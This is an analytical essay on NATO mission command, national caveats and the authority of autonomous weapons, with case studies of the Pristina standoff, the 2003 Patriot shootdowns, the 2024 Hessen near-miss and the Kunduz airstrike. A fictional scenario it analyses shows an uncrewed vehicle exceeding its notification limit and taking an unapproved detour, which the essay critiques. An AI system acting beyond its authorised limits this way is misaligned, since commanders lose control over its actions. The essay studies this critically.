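# Mission command and the chain of command when an AI system acts without explicit authorisation in a multinational alliance

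## How a NATO force delegates authority

Mission command is a way of commanding armed forces in which the superior states a task's purpose and limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, uses it as the basis for how its commanders work. The practice developed among human officers who trained together and learned to judge one another. Armed forces are now giving parts of the same work to machines that can sense, choose and act with little human intervention. Such a machine is in some respects in the position of a junior officer, with a task, limits and a choice of means. If it does something nobody ordered, people have to establish who had authority over it, whether that authority covered the act, and who is accountable for the result.

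All of this is harder in an alliance than in a single army. Each member state sets conditions when it lends its forces to an allied commander, and keeps its own rules about when those forces may shoot. An officer from one state may direct a drone that belongs to another over the territory of a third. NATO designed its arrangements for people and crewed units, and the disputes about machines are largely about how far those arrangements can apply to them.

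### Mission command

Mission command dates from the Prussian army's reforms of the nineteenth century, and officers still use its German name, *Auftragstaktik*. Technology had made battles so spread out and fast that generals could no longer direct them from the centre, as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay on command and AI, recounts. Generals therefore set the battle's purpose and let their subordinate commanders decide how to achieve it. John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel whose "observe, orient, decide, act" loop many armies use to describe decision-making, compared the arrangement to a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent, and in return the superior grants wide freedom over the means.

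NATO made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022, when it revised its top-level doctrine, *AJP-01*. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) defines it more fully as centralised planning with clear guidance and intent, combined with decentralised execution, "describing the 'what', without necessarily prescribing the 'how'".

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* challenges the phrase "centralised planning", arguing that only the intent should be central. If headquarters plans and subordinates only execute, mission command means almost nothing, since even the Russian army, with its rigid, detailed orders, leaves execution to the people on the spot. This objection matters more for machines than for officers. A homing torpedo executes somebody else's plan, so it would count as a subordinate under mission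 command if execution were all that was delegated. If only the intent were central, a machine would have to change the plan when the plan no longer served its purpose.

The commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions for success, makes such a change legitimate. NATO wants subordinates to understand the purpose well enough to continue without further orders when events depart from the plan. It also wants the intent to respect the law and include a clear statement on protecting civilians. Soldiers use the term "disciplined initiative" for independent action that serves the purpose and stays within these limits.

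Suppose a brigade commander orders a company to seize a bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross the river and relieve a besieged town. The company commander finds the bridge destroyed and her radio dead, but a local farmer shows her a usable ford four kilometres downstream. She takes the ford instead and sends a runner back with the news. She has departed from the wording of her order but done her duty, because the order stated why the brigade needed the bridge. If her orders had also closed the ground around the ford to troops, perhaps because refugees were camping there, she would have broken a limit by going there, even though it served the order's purpose.

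NATO holds that acting quickly is often less risky than waiting for more information, and it asks superiors to tolerate a reasonable level of mistakes. But the 2025 doctrine warns that units acting autonomously without a full picture of the situation may fire on their own side. It also states that commanders who delegate authority always retain responsibility.

### Who holds which authority

The forces under an allied commander still belong to the states that contributed them. When the North Atlantic Council, where member governments decide by consensus, launches an operation, each contributing state transfers limited authority over its units to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's top operational commander. The state attaches conditions of function, time and place. SACEUR then delegates parts of that authority to subordinate commanders, and no commander can delegate more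 than he received. NATO uses "transfer" for moving authority from one chain of command to another and "delegate" for passing it to a subordinate commander within the same chain.

The degrees of authority have fixed names. The 2025 doctrine defines the three broadest in its lexicon, and the two tactical ones follow NATO's standard usage.

| Degree of authority | Usual holder | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
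| Full command | The sending nation, always | Every kind of order, including administration and discipline |
| Operational command | SACEUR | Assigning missions, deploying units, reassigning forces, passing lower degrees of authority on |
| Operational control | The commander of a joint task force | Directing forces for specified missions, usually with limits of function, time or place; no splitting of a unit's components for separate use |
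| Tactical command | A commander further down | Assigning tasks within the mission that higher authority has set |
| Tactical control | A local commander | Detailed direction of movements and manoeuvres for a task |

If a state places an air-defence battery under an allied commander's operational control, the commander can send it to guard a particular port for a month. He cannot keep its radar at the port and send its launchers elsewhere without further agreement, and he cannot discipline its crew. The sending state may also keep some control over maintenance and supply. The doctrine does not settle whether a software update counts as maintenance. If it does, the sending state, not the allied commander, decides how an automated battery will behave after an update.

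Every contingent therefore falls under two chains of command, the allied one and a national one that runs back to its own government. A machine in that contingent is subject to both, though it holds a place in neither. NATO defines command as authority vested in a member of the armed forces and describes it as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that involves personal responsibility and accountability. NATO also defines delegation as passing from a commander to a subordinate commander. It seems to follow that nobody delegates authority to a machine in NATO's sense. A commander employs it as he employs a gun, and whatever it does happens either under his authority or without any. Some proposals for autonomous systems depend on treating machines as subordinates, which stretches the doctrine.

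### Rules of engagement, caveats and the red card

Rules of engagement are directives that define when, where and how a force may use force. The Council authorises them along with the operation plan. A commander at any level may request a change through the chain of command, giving reasons, but only the Council can grant it. Officers may use their initiative only within the rules, so an officer who thinks them too restrictive for the mission cannot exceed them by appealing to the commander's intent.

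NATO recognises an inherent right of individuals and units to defend themselves against an attack or an imminent one, and its rules of engagement do not limit that right. Nations interpret the right differently, however, and some forbid deadly force to protect property. If an uncrewed vehicle is attacked and fires back with no soldier nearby, one ally may see a unit defending itself, while another may see the use of deadly force to protect property.

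Besides following the common rules, member states impose national caveats, which restrict what their own forces may do under allied command. *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* (Tidey, Euronews, October 2025) gives examples. In Afghanistan, some allies limited where their troops could deploy, which weapons they could carry and when they could use them. In air policing, one state may let its pilots shoot down an intruder based on a radar reading, while another requires someone to see it first. NATO leaders discussed reducing caveats at a summit in Riga in 2006, with little result. Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Tidey that this is because caveats concern citizens dying or killing in NATO's name, a decision governments hold on to above all others.

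One common caveat requires the senior officer of a national contingent to get approval from home before the contingent joins any new operation. Soldiers call this power to refuse the "red card". The officer who holds it declines a task on behalf of a state, and the allied commander cannot overrule him because that state keeps full command of its forces. The procedure works only if the officer has time to consult his government. When a weapon has seconds to respond to an incoming missile, no national officer can intervene before each shot. A government that wants a veto has to exercise it earlier, by setting the conditions under which the crew may switch the weapon to automatic.

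### Pristina airfield, 1999

The best-known national override in NATO's history took place in Kosovo in June 1999, after the alliance's air campaign against Yugoslavia. A NATO-led force under the British general Sir Mike Jackson was about to enter Kosovo. Russian troops who had been serving as peacekeepers in Bosnia drove to the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and arrived before it on 12 June. General Wesley Clark, the American who was then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), feared that Moscow would fly in reinforcements and set up its own sector. On 13 June he told Jackson to block the runways.

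Jackson declined. According to Clark's published account, Jackson told him that Clark did not have the authority to give such an order. Clark answered that he did, as SACEUR, and that NATO's secretary general backed him. Jackson replied that he was not going to start a third world war for Clark.

National governments then took over the dispute. Jackson had the support of General Sir Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, and the US government did not insist. Governments dealt with the danger in other ways. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria kept Russian transport aircraft out of their airspace, and American and Russian ministers agreed the terms of Russia's part in the peacekeeping force later that month.

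Clark was Jackson's superior on the organisation chart, but his order failed because he had only as much authority over allied forces as their governments were willing to allow. Unlike the company commander at the ford, who accepted her task and found another way to carry it out, Jackson judged that the task itself might cause a war, and he could take that judgement to his government. An automated barrier vehicle with the same order could not have done that. It would have stopped only if somebody had foreseen the situation and written a prohibition into its instructions, and the Russian dash to the airfield had surprised most people at NATO.

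### What "without explicit authorisation" can mean

Writers on autonomous weapons usually classify them by the human's role in the decision to attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved that attack. A human on the loop supervises a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once someone has activated the weapon. The US Department of Defense instead counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, whether or not a human supervises it.

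A single weapon can move between these positions. A supervised drone has a human on the loop until an enemy jams the radio link, which puts the human out of the loop whether or not anyone planned it. States also differ over the authority threshold, the point at which their rules require a human decision before a system may act.

The standard of meaningful human control underlies much of this debate but has no agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report four elements that recur in attempts to define it: operators with enough training and information to make informed decisions, a real chance to intervene in time, a system that testing has shown to be predictable and reliable, and a framework of accountability throughout the system's life. They consider the standard too restrictive for war and propose replacing it with meaningful human command,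 under which a machine would act within a commander's intent.

These terms do not establish whether anyone authorised a given act. A weapon can fire within orders with no human in the loop, and an operator in the loop can approve a strike they had no authority to approve. The phrase "without explicit authorisation" adds to the confusion because people use it for three different situations.

In many cases, a commander has given the machine advance authorisation by approving a class of shots within stated limits of area, time and target. For example, a captain might set a ship's close-in gun to fire at any missile on a collision course. The gun then fires without specific authorisation, which is a person's approval of one particular act. If it hits the wrong thing while working within its limits, the inquiry should start with whoever chose the limits and with the information they had.

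In other cases an authorisation exists, but people disagree about what it covers or, as Clark and Jackson did, about whether the person who gave it was entitled to. Alliances are prone to such disputes because their forces are under both an allied and a national chain of command. A shot may fall within the allied commander's orders but breach a caveat set by the state that owns the weapon. The machine would then have had authority under the allied chain's rules but not under the national chain's.

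Acting outside authority means doing something that neither a specific nor an advance authorisation covers. For example, a drone with permission to attack vehicles inside a marked area acts outside its authority if it attacks one elsewhere. Whether an action is within authority doesn't depend on its outcome. The drone may destroy a lawful target outside its area, and the ship's gun may kill friendly forces while obeying every limit.

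The boundaries between these situations are less clear than the definitions suggest. In a fictional mission that Hepworth and colleagues wrote to illustrate their proposal, a commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the expected journey time, the vehicle must notify him with a recommendation. It first slows down to avoid raising dust, which adds 2 to 3% and is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway along and approves it.

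Hepworth and colleagues concede that the detour was at first unapproved and that the vehicle had exceeded its threshold, but they still count the episode as mission command working as it should. It could equally be described as a disputed authorisation. The order required notice and a recommendation, but did not cover what to do if the link failed. The commander's later approval shows that he was content with the result, but not that the vehicle had authority when it left the track. The difference matters little in this case, because the vehicle was carrying a casualty and the detour was short. But the same reasoning would excuse an armed vehicle that attacked a target just outside its permitted area without authorisation.

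### Which principles of mission command a machine can meet

Hepworth and colleagues examined how far a machine could serve as a subordinate. They compared the doctrine of NATO and five Western armed forces and identified the six principles of mission command that recur most often. They started from a set of ratings that Robert Bunker had published in 2020 for the Association of the United States Army, which they then revised.

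| Principle | What it requires | Bunker's rating, 2020 | Revised rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions, from shared experience | No | No |
| Shared understanding | A common grasp of the problem, the purpose and the risks | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Acting towards the purpose and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Working from a required result without a set method | Yes and no | Yes |
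| Disciplined initiative | Independent action within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, "functionally bounded" |
| Risk acceptance | Managing accepted risk and acting decisively | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust is the only outright failure, and both assessments agree on it. A commander can come to trust a machine by watching it perform, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return and has no shared experience or common belief to base trust on. Hepworth and colleagues think this one-way reliance could be enough for a mission like the one in their story, if the machine proves reliable and humans keep oversight.

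That is a larger concession in NATO than in some national armies, because NATO names only two fundamentals of mission command, trust and mutual understanding, and makes a subordinate's freedom depend on how far the commander trusts him. A commander who knows an officer's character can trust her in situations neither of them foresaw, because he has some idea of what she will do. For a machine he has only test results, which are little guide to how it will behave in conditions the tests left out. It would therefore be prudent to give the machine less freedom, but that removes much of the reason for commanding it by intent.

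The "yes" for shared understanding, the other fundamental, has little support. On this account, the machine has a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints. But Hepworth and colleagues also complain that researchers have measured only how well humans understand machines, and that the machine's side is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", so "unknown" would be a better rating.

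The remaining upgrades rest on the same fictional mission, in which the machine's actions were also scripted. No trial supports them. The case for mission orders is the most convincing of the four, because a computer can use an instruction that sets a required result and constraints, at least for simple tasks. Intent can work in the same way once somebody has translated it into terms the machine can process, but uncertainty on the battlefield erodes the context on which the translation relied. The "yes" for disciplined initiative is based on a vehicle that crossed the only numerical limit its commander had set for the route.

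Risk acceptance is the only item to which both assessments give a doubtful "yes". Machines can calculate risk, and the vehicle in the story presents three routes with the odds for each. The commander chooses the route and decides how much danger to tolerate. To officers, accepting a risk also means answering for it if it goes wrong, and that responsibility stays with the commander.

Officers in the alliance do not all practise mission command in the same way. For *Multinational Mission Command*, Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders about the gap between doctrine and practice. They found that NATO commanders lack some of the means a national army has to instil mission command in its own people, and they recommend that commanders have the doctrine read and discussed, arrange training in prudent risk-taking, and use simple language. The interviews cover only senior leaders'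 views, and a study of platoons in the field might find something else. But Ochs, who studied binational and multinational units in *Mission Command*, also found that members understand the idea differently, and that this affects how willing superiors are to hand over trust and responsibility. NATO accepts that trust is harder to build in multinational forces that lack shared experience, and that nobody can assume mutual understanding there.

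These differences are likely to extend to machines. Hepworth and colleagues expect an autonomous system to reflect the values and outlook of the nation that produced it. An officer who is unsure what a foreign superior means can ask, and will learn his habits after some months of working together. A machine will keep interpreting orders as its makers programmed it to until someone changes the software, and that person may well answer to the sending nation rather than the allied commander.

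## Allied air defences that fired on allied aircraft, 2003 and 2024

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the war in Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot's software, which sorts radar tracks into types of target, had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American surveillance drone over the Red Sea, but both missed.

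Neither case involved artificial intelligence in the current sense. Patriot applied fixed criteria that people had written in advance, and officers aboard the frigate Hessen decided that the drone was hostile. Both cases also took place outside NATO command, the first during a US-led coalition's war in Iraq and the second during a European Union operation. They still bear on the problem of machines in a chain of command. In the first, people fired because of a machine's output. In the second, one ally's uncrewed aircraft flew through an area where another ally's crew had authority to shoot.

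### Identification friend or foe

Air-defence crews tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones partly through identification friend or foe (IFF). A battery or ship sends a radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically answers with the correct code. IFF has five modes, which can work alone or together, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. All coalition aircraft over Iraq used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, unlike Mode 4.

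A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft will also be silent if its transponder is broken or its crew has switched it off, and a battery without the right codes may get no usable answer from it. Air defence crews therefore need other evidence before they treat a silent aircraft as hostile, and in both incidents that evidence misled them.

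The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq in 2003, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The size of the air campaign made even rare failures dangerous. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and had some 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had been able to see every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances of a mistake, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three. Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft during the war.

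### How the battery came to fire on the Tornado

Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles in the war and had no assigned role against aircraft. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Its crew would therefore fire on an aircraft only if they mistook it for a missile.

Two headquarters had authority over the battery. The land commander, at Camp Doha in Kuwait, held operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defences. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence and coordinated airspace use. An American general ran the centre with a senior British officer on his team, and liaison staff worked in both headquarters. On paper, the centre therefore managed the Tornado's route home and controlled the battery that shot it down.

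The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. The British board nevertheless found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the flight. The most likely cause was a failure in the transponder's power supply, and the board learned that the cockpit might not display some failures of that kind. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault. They followed the published speed and height for a normal return. The return procedure did not account for the position of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles.

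The Tornado's pilot began his descent towards Ali Al Salem air base at just under 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight towards them. The software assigns this symbol when a track's flight profile and other characteristics match its stored criteria. The descending Tornado met these criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

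The crew interrogated the track and got no reply. This added little to the information they had from the symbol, because the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the software's criteria, though it may have looked like separate confirmation. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the board counted this as a factor because it made the accident more likely. It is uncertain whether the Tornado would have answered in Mode 1, since a power failure might have disabled the whole transponder.

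The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, relayed through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The board thought the missing equipment might also explain why the crew had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. Above all, the crew could not see the wider air picture. Seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working transponder. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning the crew were cut off from other units, not that the weapon acted without them.

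The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training taught them to recognise generic threats, but did not focus on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. They launched under rules of engagement that allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

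The self-defence rule in effect authorised the crew in advance to fire on a class of targets, and they relied on the software to identify what belonged to that class. The board accepted that the crew had complied with the rule, but found that the rule was not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from this kind of mistake.

### Crews trained to trust the software

The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

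A hypothetical error rate shows why the ratio matters. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would produce 41 false warnings alongside nine real ones, and a crew who believed every warning would be wrong about four times in five. In a war with 500 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same error rate would produce one false warning among some 500 real ones, and believing the software would be sensible. The crew had even less reason to trust the label on the Tornado than the first example suggests, because neither the British board nor the Defense Science Board mentions any Iraqi anti-radiation missile fired at a Patriot battery.

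John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and operators have few chances to influence what it does.

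Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping the first wave of a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Early studies, including Hawley's, found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous situations badly, and the Army at first told units not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. According to Hawley, its apparent success made the Army complacent, and the Army then gave operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced people. He had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything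 that went wrong in Iraq.

The British board wrote that the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, but did not specify which mode the battery was in. Hawley implies that units were using automatic mode at the time, since he describes how they could remain in it afterwards. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, which would apply even if this crew did press the button. By his account, the Army taught crews that the correct way to work was to accept the machine's output without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

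The second friendly aircraft, a US Navy F-18, was lost after commanders had tried to prevent another such loss. They wanted targets checked again before anyone fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

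The F-18 case is closer than the Tornado case to a machine acting without an order to fire. The director had authority to order an engagement but did not mean to order one. His preparatory order led to a shot because someone had earlier set the batteries to automatic mode. A human subordinate given the same order would have prepared to fire and waited. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

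### Who answered for the Tornado

British and American investigators worked in parallel and shared their evidence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", following existing procedures and rules of engagement. CENTCOM officials traced the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. On the same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the crew's misidentification of the aircraft, and that no single cause was to blame. Five of the eight contributory factors identified by the British board concerned Patriot, its rules or its crew.

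The British summary does not blame any individual. Britain could not make the US Army change Patriot. The ministry published five of the board's twelve recommendations, including that the full report be sent to the American boards and that British liaison officers at CENTCOM follow up on what the Americans did. Britain could act more directly on its own aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added recommendations that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and response with a controlling authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of transponder failure. Attribution, the legal step of deciding whose act it was, was simple because nobody doubted that the battery was American.

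The only punishment Hawley mentions on the American side concerns the F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both shootdowns had, he argued, done what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley's defence of the crews shifts responsibility to the people who designed, bought and fielded the system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents, uses the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases. According to Hawley, the Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start of a programme and leaves most serious testing until the end, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. If he is right, officials and engineers made some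 of the decisive choices years before the war, and an inquiry into a single night's shooting is unlikely to examine those choices.

The US military made its most drastic change after Patriot shot down the F-18. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required authorisation for each shot. Rules of engagement could not have gone that far under NATO doctrine. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

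The Defense Science Board preferred to give operators more oversight and control through new software, displays and training. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and began to teach crews to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

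### The Hessen and the unclaimed drone

At least three separate missions were operating in the same area of the Red Sea. The Hessen belonged to Aspides, an EU operation to protect merchant ships from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that was attacking them with missiles and drones. Seventeen EU states and Norway took part, according to the German Ministry of Defence's *Bundestag beschließt Mandat für EUNAVFOR Aspides*, and five countries sent ships. The United States led another coalition, Prosperity Guardian, through a naval headquarters in Bahrain. The drone, an MQ-9 Reaper, was on a separate counter-terrorism operation, according to a report in the magazine Spiegel cited in The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*.

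The German parliament approved the Hessen's part in the mission on 23 February 2024, and the ship was in the area within days. Most accounts date the shooting to 26 February, but the German government's briefing to parliament gives the 24th and an American official gave the 27th. The frigate's radar picked up an unknown drone that sent no IFF signal. At least 15 merchant ships were nearby. According to the briefing, as quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire*, the crew called on the drone to identify itself, without success. They also queried the allies.

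Accounts differ over whom the Hessen's crew asked about the drone and what they heard back. Stenzel and Posey write in *Analyzing the German Frigate Hessen's Near-Miss of a U.S. Drone* that the ship bypassed the Aspides flagship and asked the Bahrain headquarters for an update on its air picture, and that the reply led the crew to classify the drone as hostile. Marineforum reports that the crew queried both coalitions without result. In DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024), German officials describe the procedure as a check with allies followed by "no or a negative response". The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* blames failed communications, though The War Zone applies the same remark by a ministry spokesman to the missiles. These differences matter for judging the crew, who had some ground for treating the drone as an enemy if a headquarters had replied that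 it had no aircraft there, but not if they simply heard nothing.

The drone belonged to an ally. According to *Gaining war experience*, neither operation's centre knew of the flight, which would explain why neither claimed it. It is unclear why they had not been told. Stenzel, a German army colonel, and Posey, a US Navy commander, suggest that the Bahrain headquarters either lacked a clear picture or could not share what it knew because the drone's mission was secret. Marineforum's editors hint that the Reaper was working for "another agency", and add that US ships in some operations withhold their shared radar picture from allies outside an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking states. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences by well-informed outsiders.

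The structure of the missions would have made it hard for the crew to find out in any case. France, Spain and Italy were each directing their ships in the area from their own capitals. The Italian admiral who was to lead the Aspides force at sea was still waiting for his parliament's approval, which came on 5 March. The EU already had a headquarters at Larissa in Greece, but marineforum doubts that anyone was yet coordinating the ships closely. Stenzel and Posey note that newer radar systems, which can compare a target's electronic signature with a database, might have recognised a Reaper without its transponder. The German navy had been trying to update its systems since 2006, and the upgrade will not be complete before 2027.

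The commander of the frigate Hessen ordered the crew to fire two Standard Missile 2 interceptors. Both missed the Reaper because of a technical fault in one of the ship's radar systems. A day or so later, the Hessen shot down two Houthi drones with other weapons.

B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024) reports that Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, the head of the German navy, defended the crew. Kaack said that the commander had followed procedure, firing under the agreed rules and after consulting his superiors, and that he would have done the same himself. Mission command requires this tolerance from superiors. But if the crew followed procedure and still fired at an ally, another crew could do the same.

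The only correction that the German authorities have made public concerns why the ship missed. The crew and naval experts ashore found and fixed the radar fault and adapted the fire-control settings for longer ranges. These changes made the ship more likely to hit the next unidentified drone, but no better able to tell whose it was. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that CENTCOM said it was investigating with the EU and aimed to keep allied aircraft and ships safely apart. Neither appears to have published a result. In August 2024, *Only the highest standards are good enough!* (Schlüter, 2024) reported that analysis of the ship's deployment was still under way and that military security limited what its commander could discuss. The two operations had planned to share their situation pictures of the area, but this would not have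 identified the Reaper if neither operation's centre knew about it.

### Authority to fire without knowledge of the target

In both incidents, the people who fired had authority to do so, and somebody else on their own side knew what the target was. The inquiries and the German navy judged the shots on that basis and found them within the rules. For the Tornado, that finding depends on how one reads the permission. The rule let the crew fire at anti-radiation missiles, and the Tornado was an aircraft, but the phrase "perceived self-defense" extends the permission to anything a crew honestly believes is a missile.

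That is a common way to treat soldiers, because others can ask whether their belief was reasonable. It works badly for a weapon that fires by itself. The machine has no belief to examine, so the permission would cover anything its software labels a missile, and no misclassification could count as acting outside authority. To preserve the limit on the weapon's authority, a state would have to permit fire only at actual missiles and make someone answerable when the software mislabels a target. For Patriot, the person answerable would have been whoever approved such broad criteria for a war against Iraq.

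More human control would probably have helped in 2003, when the Patriot crew had only a minute to act, saw a misleading symbol and had been trained in a way that discouraged doubt. In 2024, the Hessen's officers had time to call the drone, question their allies and consult their superiors before a person decided to fire. They still mistook an allied drone for a hostile one, because these steps could help only if someone they contacted knew whose drone it was and was free to tell them. On the published facts, a machine programmed to follow the same steps would also have fired.

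The Air Force's remedy for Patriot was to leave each firing decision to a headquarters that could see the wider air picture. No such headquarters seems to have existed in the Red Sea. The EU, the US-led coalition and several governments each controlled their own forces, and the Reaper's mission was outside both coalitions. If the frigate had passed the decision up its chain of command, it would have gone to people who also did not know about the Reaper.

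The Americans may have had good reason to keep the drone's flight secret. If so, they accepted the risk that an ally would shoot it down, whether or not anyone considered that risk at the time. A government can accept that risk more easily for a drone than for an aircraft with a crew, such as the two-person Tornado.

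## The Kunduz airstrike of 2009 and who answered for it

In the early hours of 4 September 2009, American aircraft bombed two hijacked fuel tankers on a sandbank in the Kunduz River in northern Afghanistan. Colonel Georg Klein, a German officer under NATO command, ordered the strike. He had obtained the aircraft by declaring that allied troops were in contact with the enemy when they were not. The bombs killed Taliban fighters and civilians, among them two brothers aged 12 and 8. No AI was involved. Prosecutors, courts and a parliamentary commission dealt with the consequences for more than eleven years.

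### The declaration that brought the aircraft

Klein commanded a base of about 1,500 soldiers near the city of Kunduz. It belonged to the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which the UN Security Council had authorised in 2001 and NATO had commanded since 2003. ISAF's commander held operational control of bases like Klein's, and a regional headquarters held tactical control. The German general who led the northern headquarters also commanded the whole German contingent, so he was Klein's superior in both the allied and national chains of command. The general learned of the strike later that morning. The fullest public account of the night is in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021).

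Insurgents had hijacked the tankers the previous day and killed one of the drivers. When the tankers got stuck on the sandbank, about seven kilometres from the base, the insurgents had people from nearby villages drain fuel to lighten them. An informant told the base about the hijacking that evening. Shortly after midnight a surveillance aircraft found the tankers and sent video of vehicles and many people around them. The informant said that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there.

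At 12.48 a.m. the aircraft ran low on fuel and left. A German staff sergeant asked ISAF headquarters for a replacement and learned he could have one only if the base declared "troops in contact", the term for ISAF soldiers facing insurgents. Klein made the declaration at about 1 a.m., though no soldiers were near the river. Two American F-15s were overhead ten minutes later.

The pilots and the command post talked for about 40 minutes. The pilots suggested a "show of force", a low pass over the tankers to scatter the people around them, but Klein refused. He also rejected the heavier bombs they recommended and chose the smallest available, with delayed fuses to limit the blast. During the night a captain called the informant at least seven times, and the informant repeated that only insurgents were present. The aircraft's infrared cameras showed the people as dots of heat, and even with a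 clearer view the pilots could not have told a Taliban fighter from a villager by his clothes. They dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49 a.m.

NATO's reports on the strike are classified, so the public knows only part of what the rules required. Press reports at the time described a requirement, in addition to enemy contact, for more than one source of intelligence, and said that the informant could not see the tankers. A commission of the German parliament concluded in 2011 that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated ISAF's rules of engagement. It found that, on the information available to it, the strike could not be considered proportionate and Klein should not have ordered it. The commission nevertheless called his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers. He had some reason to fear for them, since attacks on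 ISAF troops in the province had increased that summer and intelligence had warned of a plan to drive vehicles packed with explosives into the base.

Headquarters had authorised air support for troops in contact with the enemy, and Klein declared that his troops were in contact. Nobody checked, so the safeguard depended entirely on the honesty of the officer it was meant to restrain. A weapon allowed to fire whenever a "troops in contact" field was set would have the same weakness, and it would matter little whether a hurried officer or another machine set the field.

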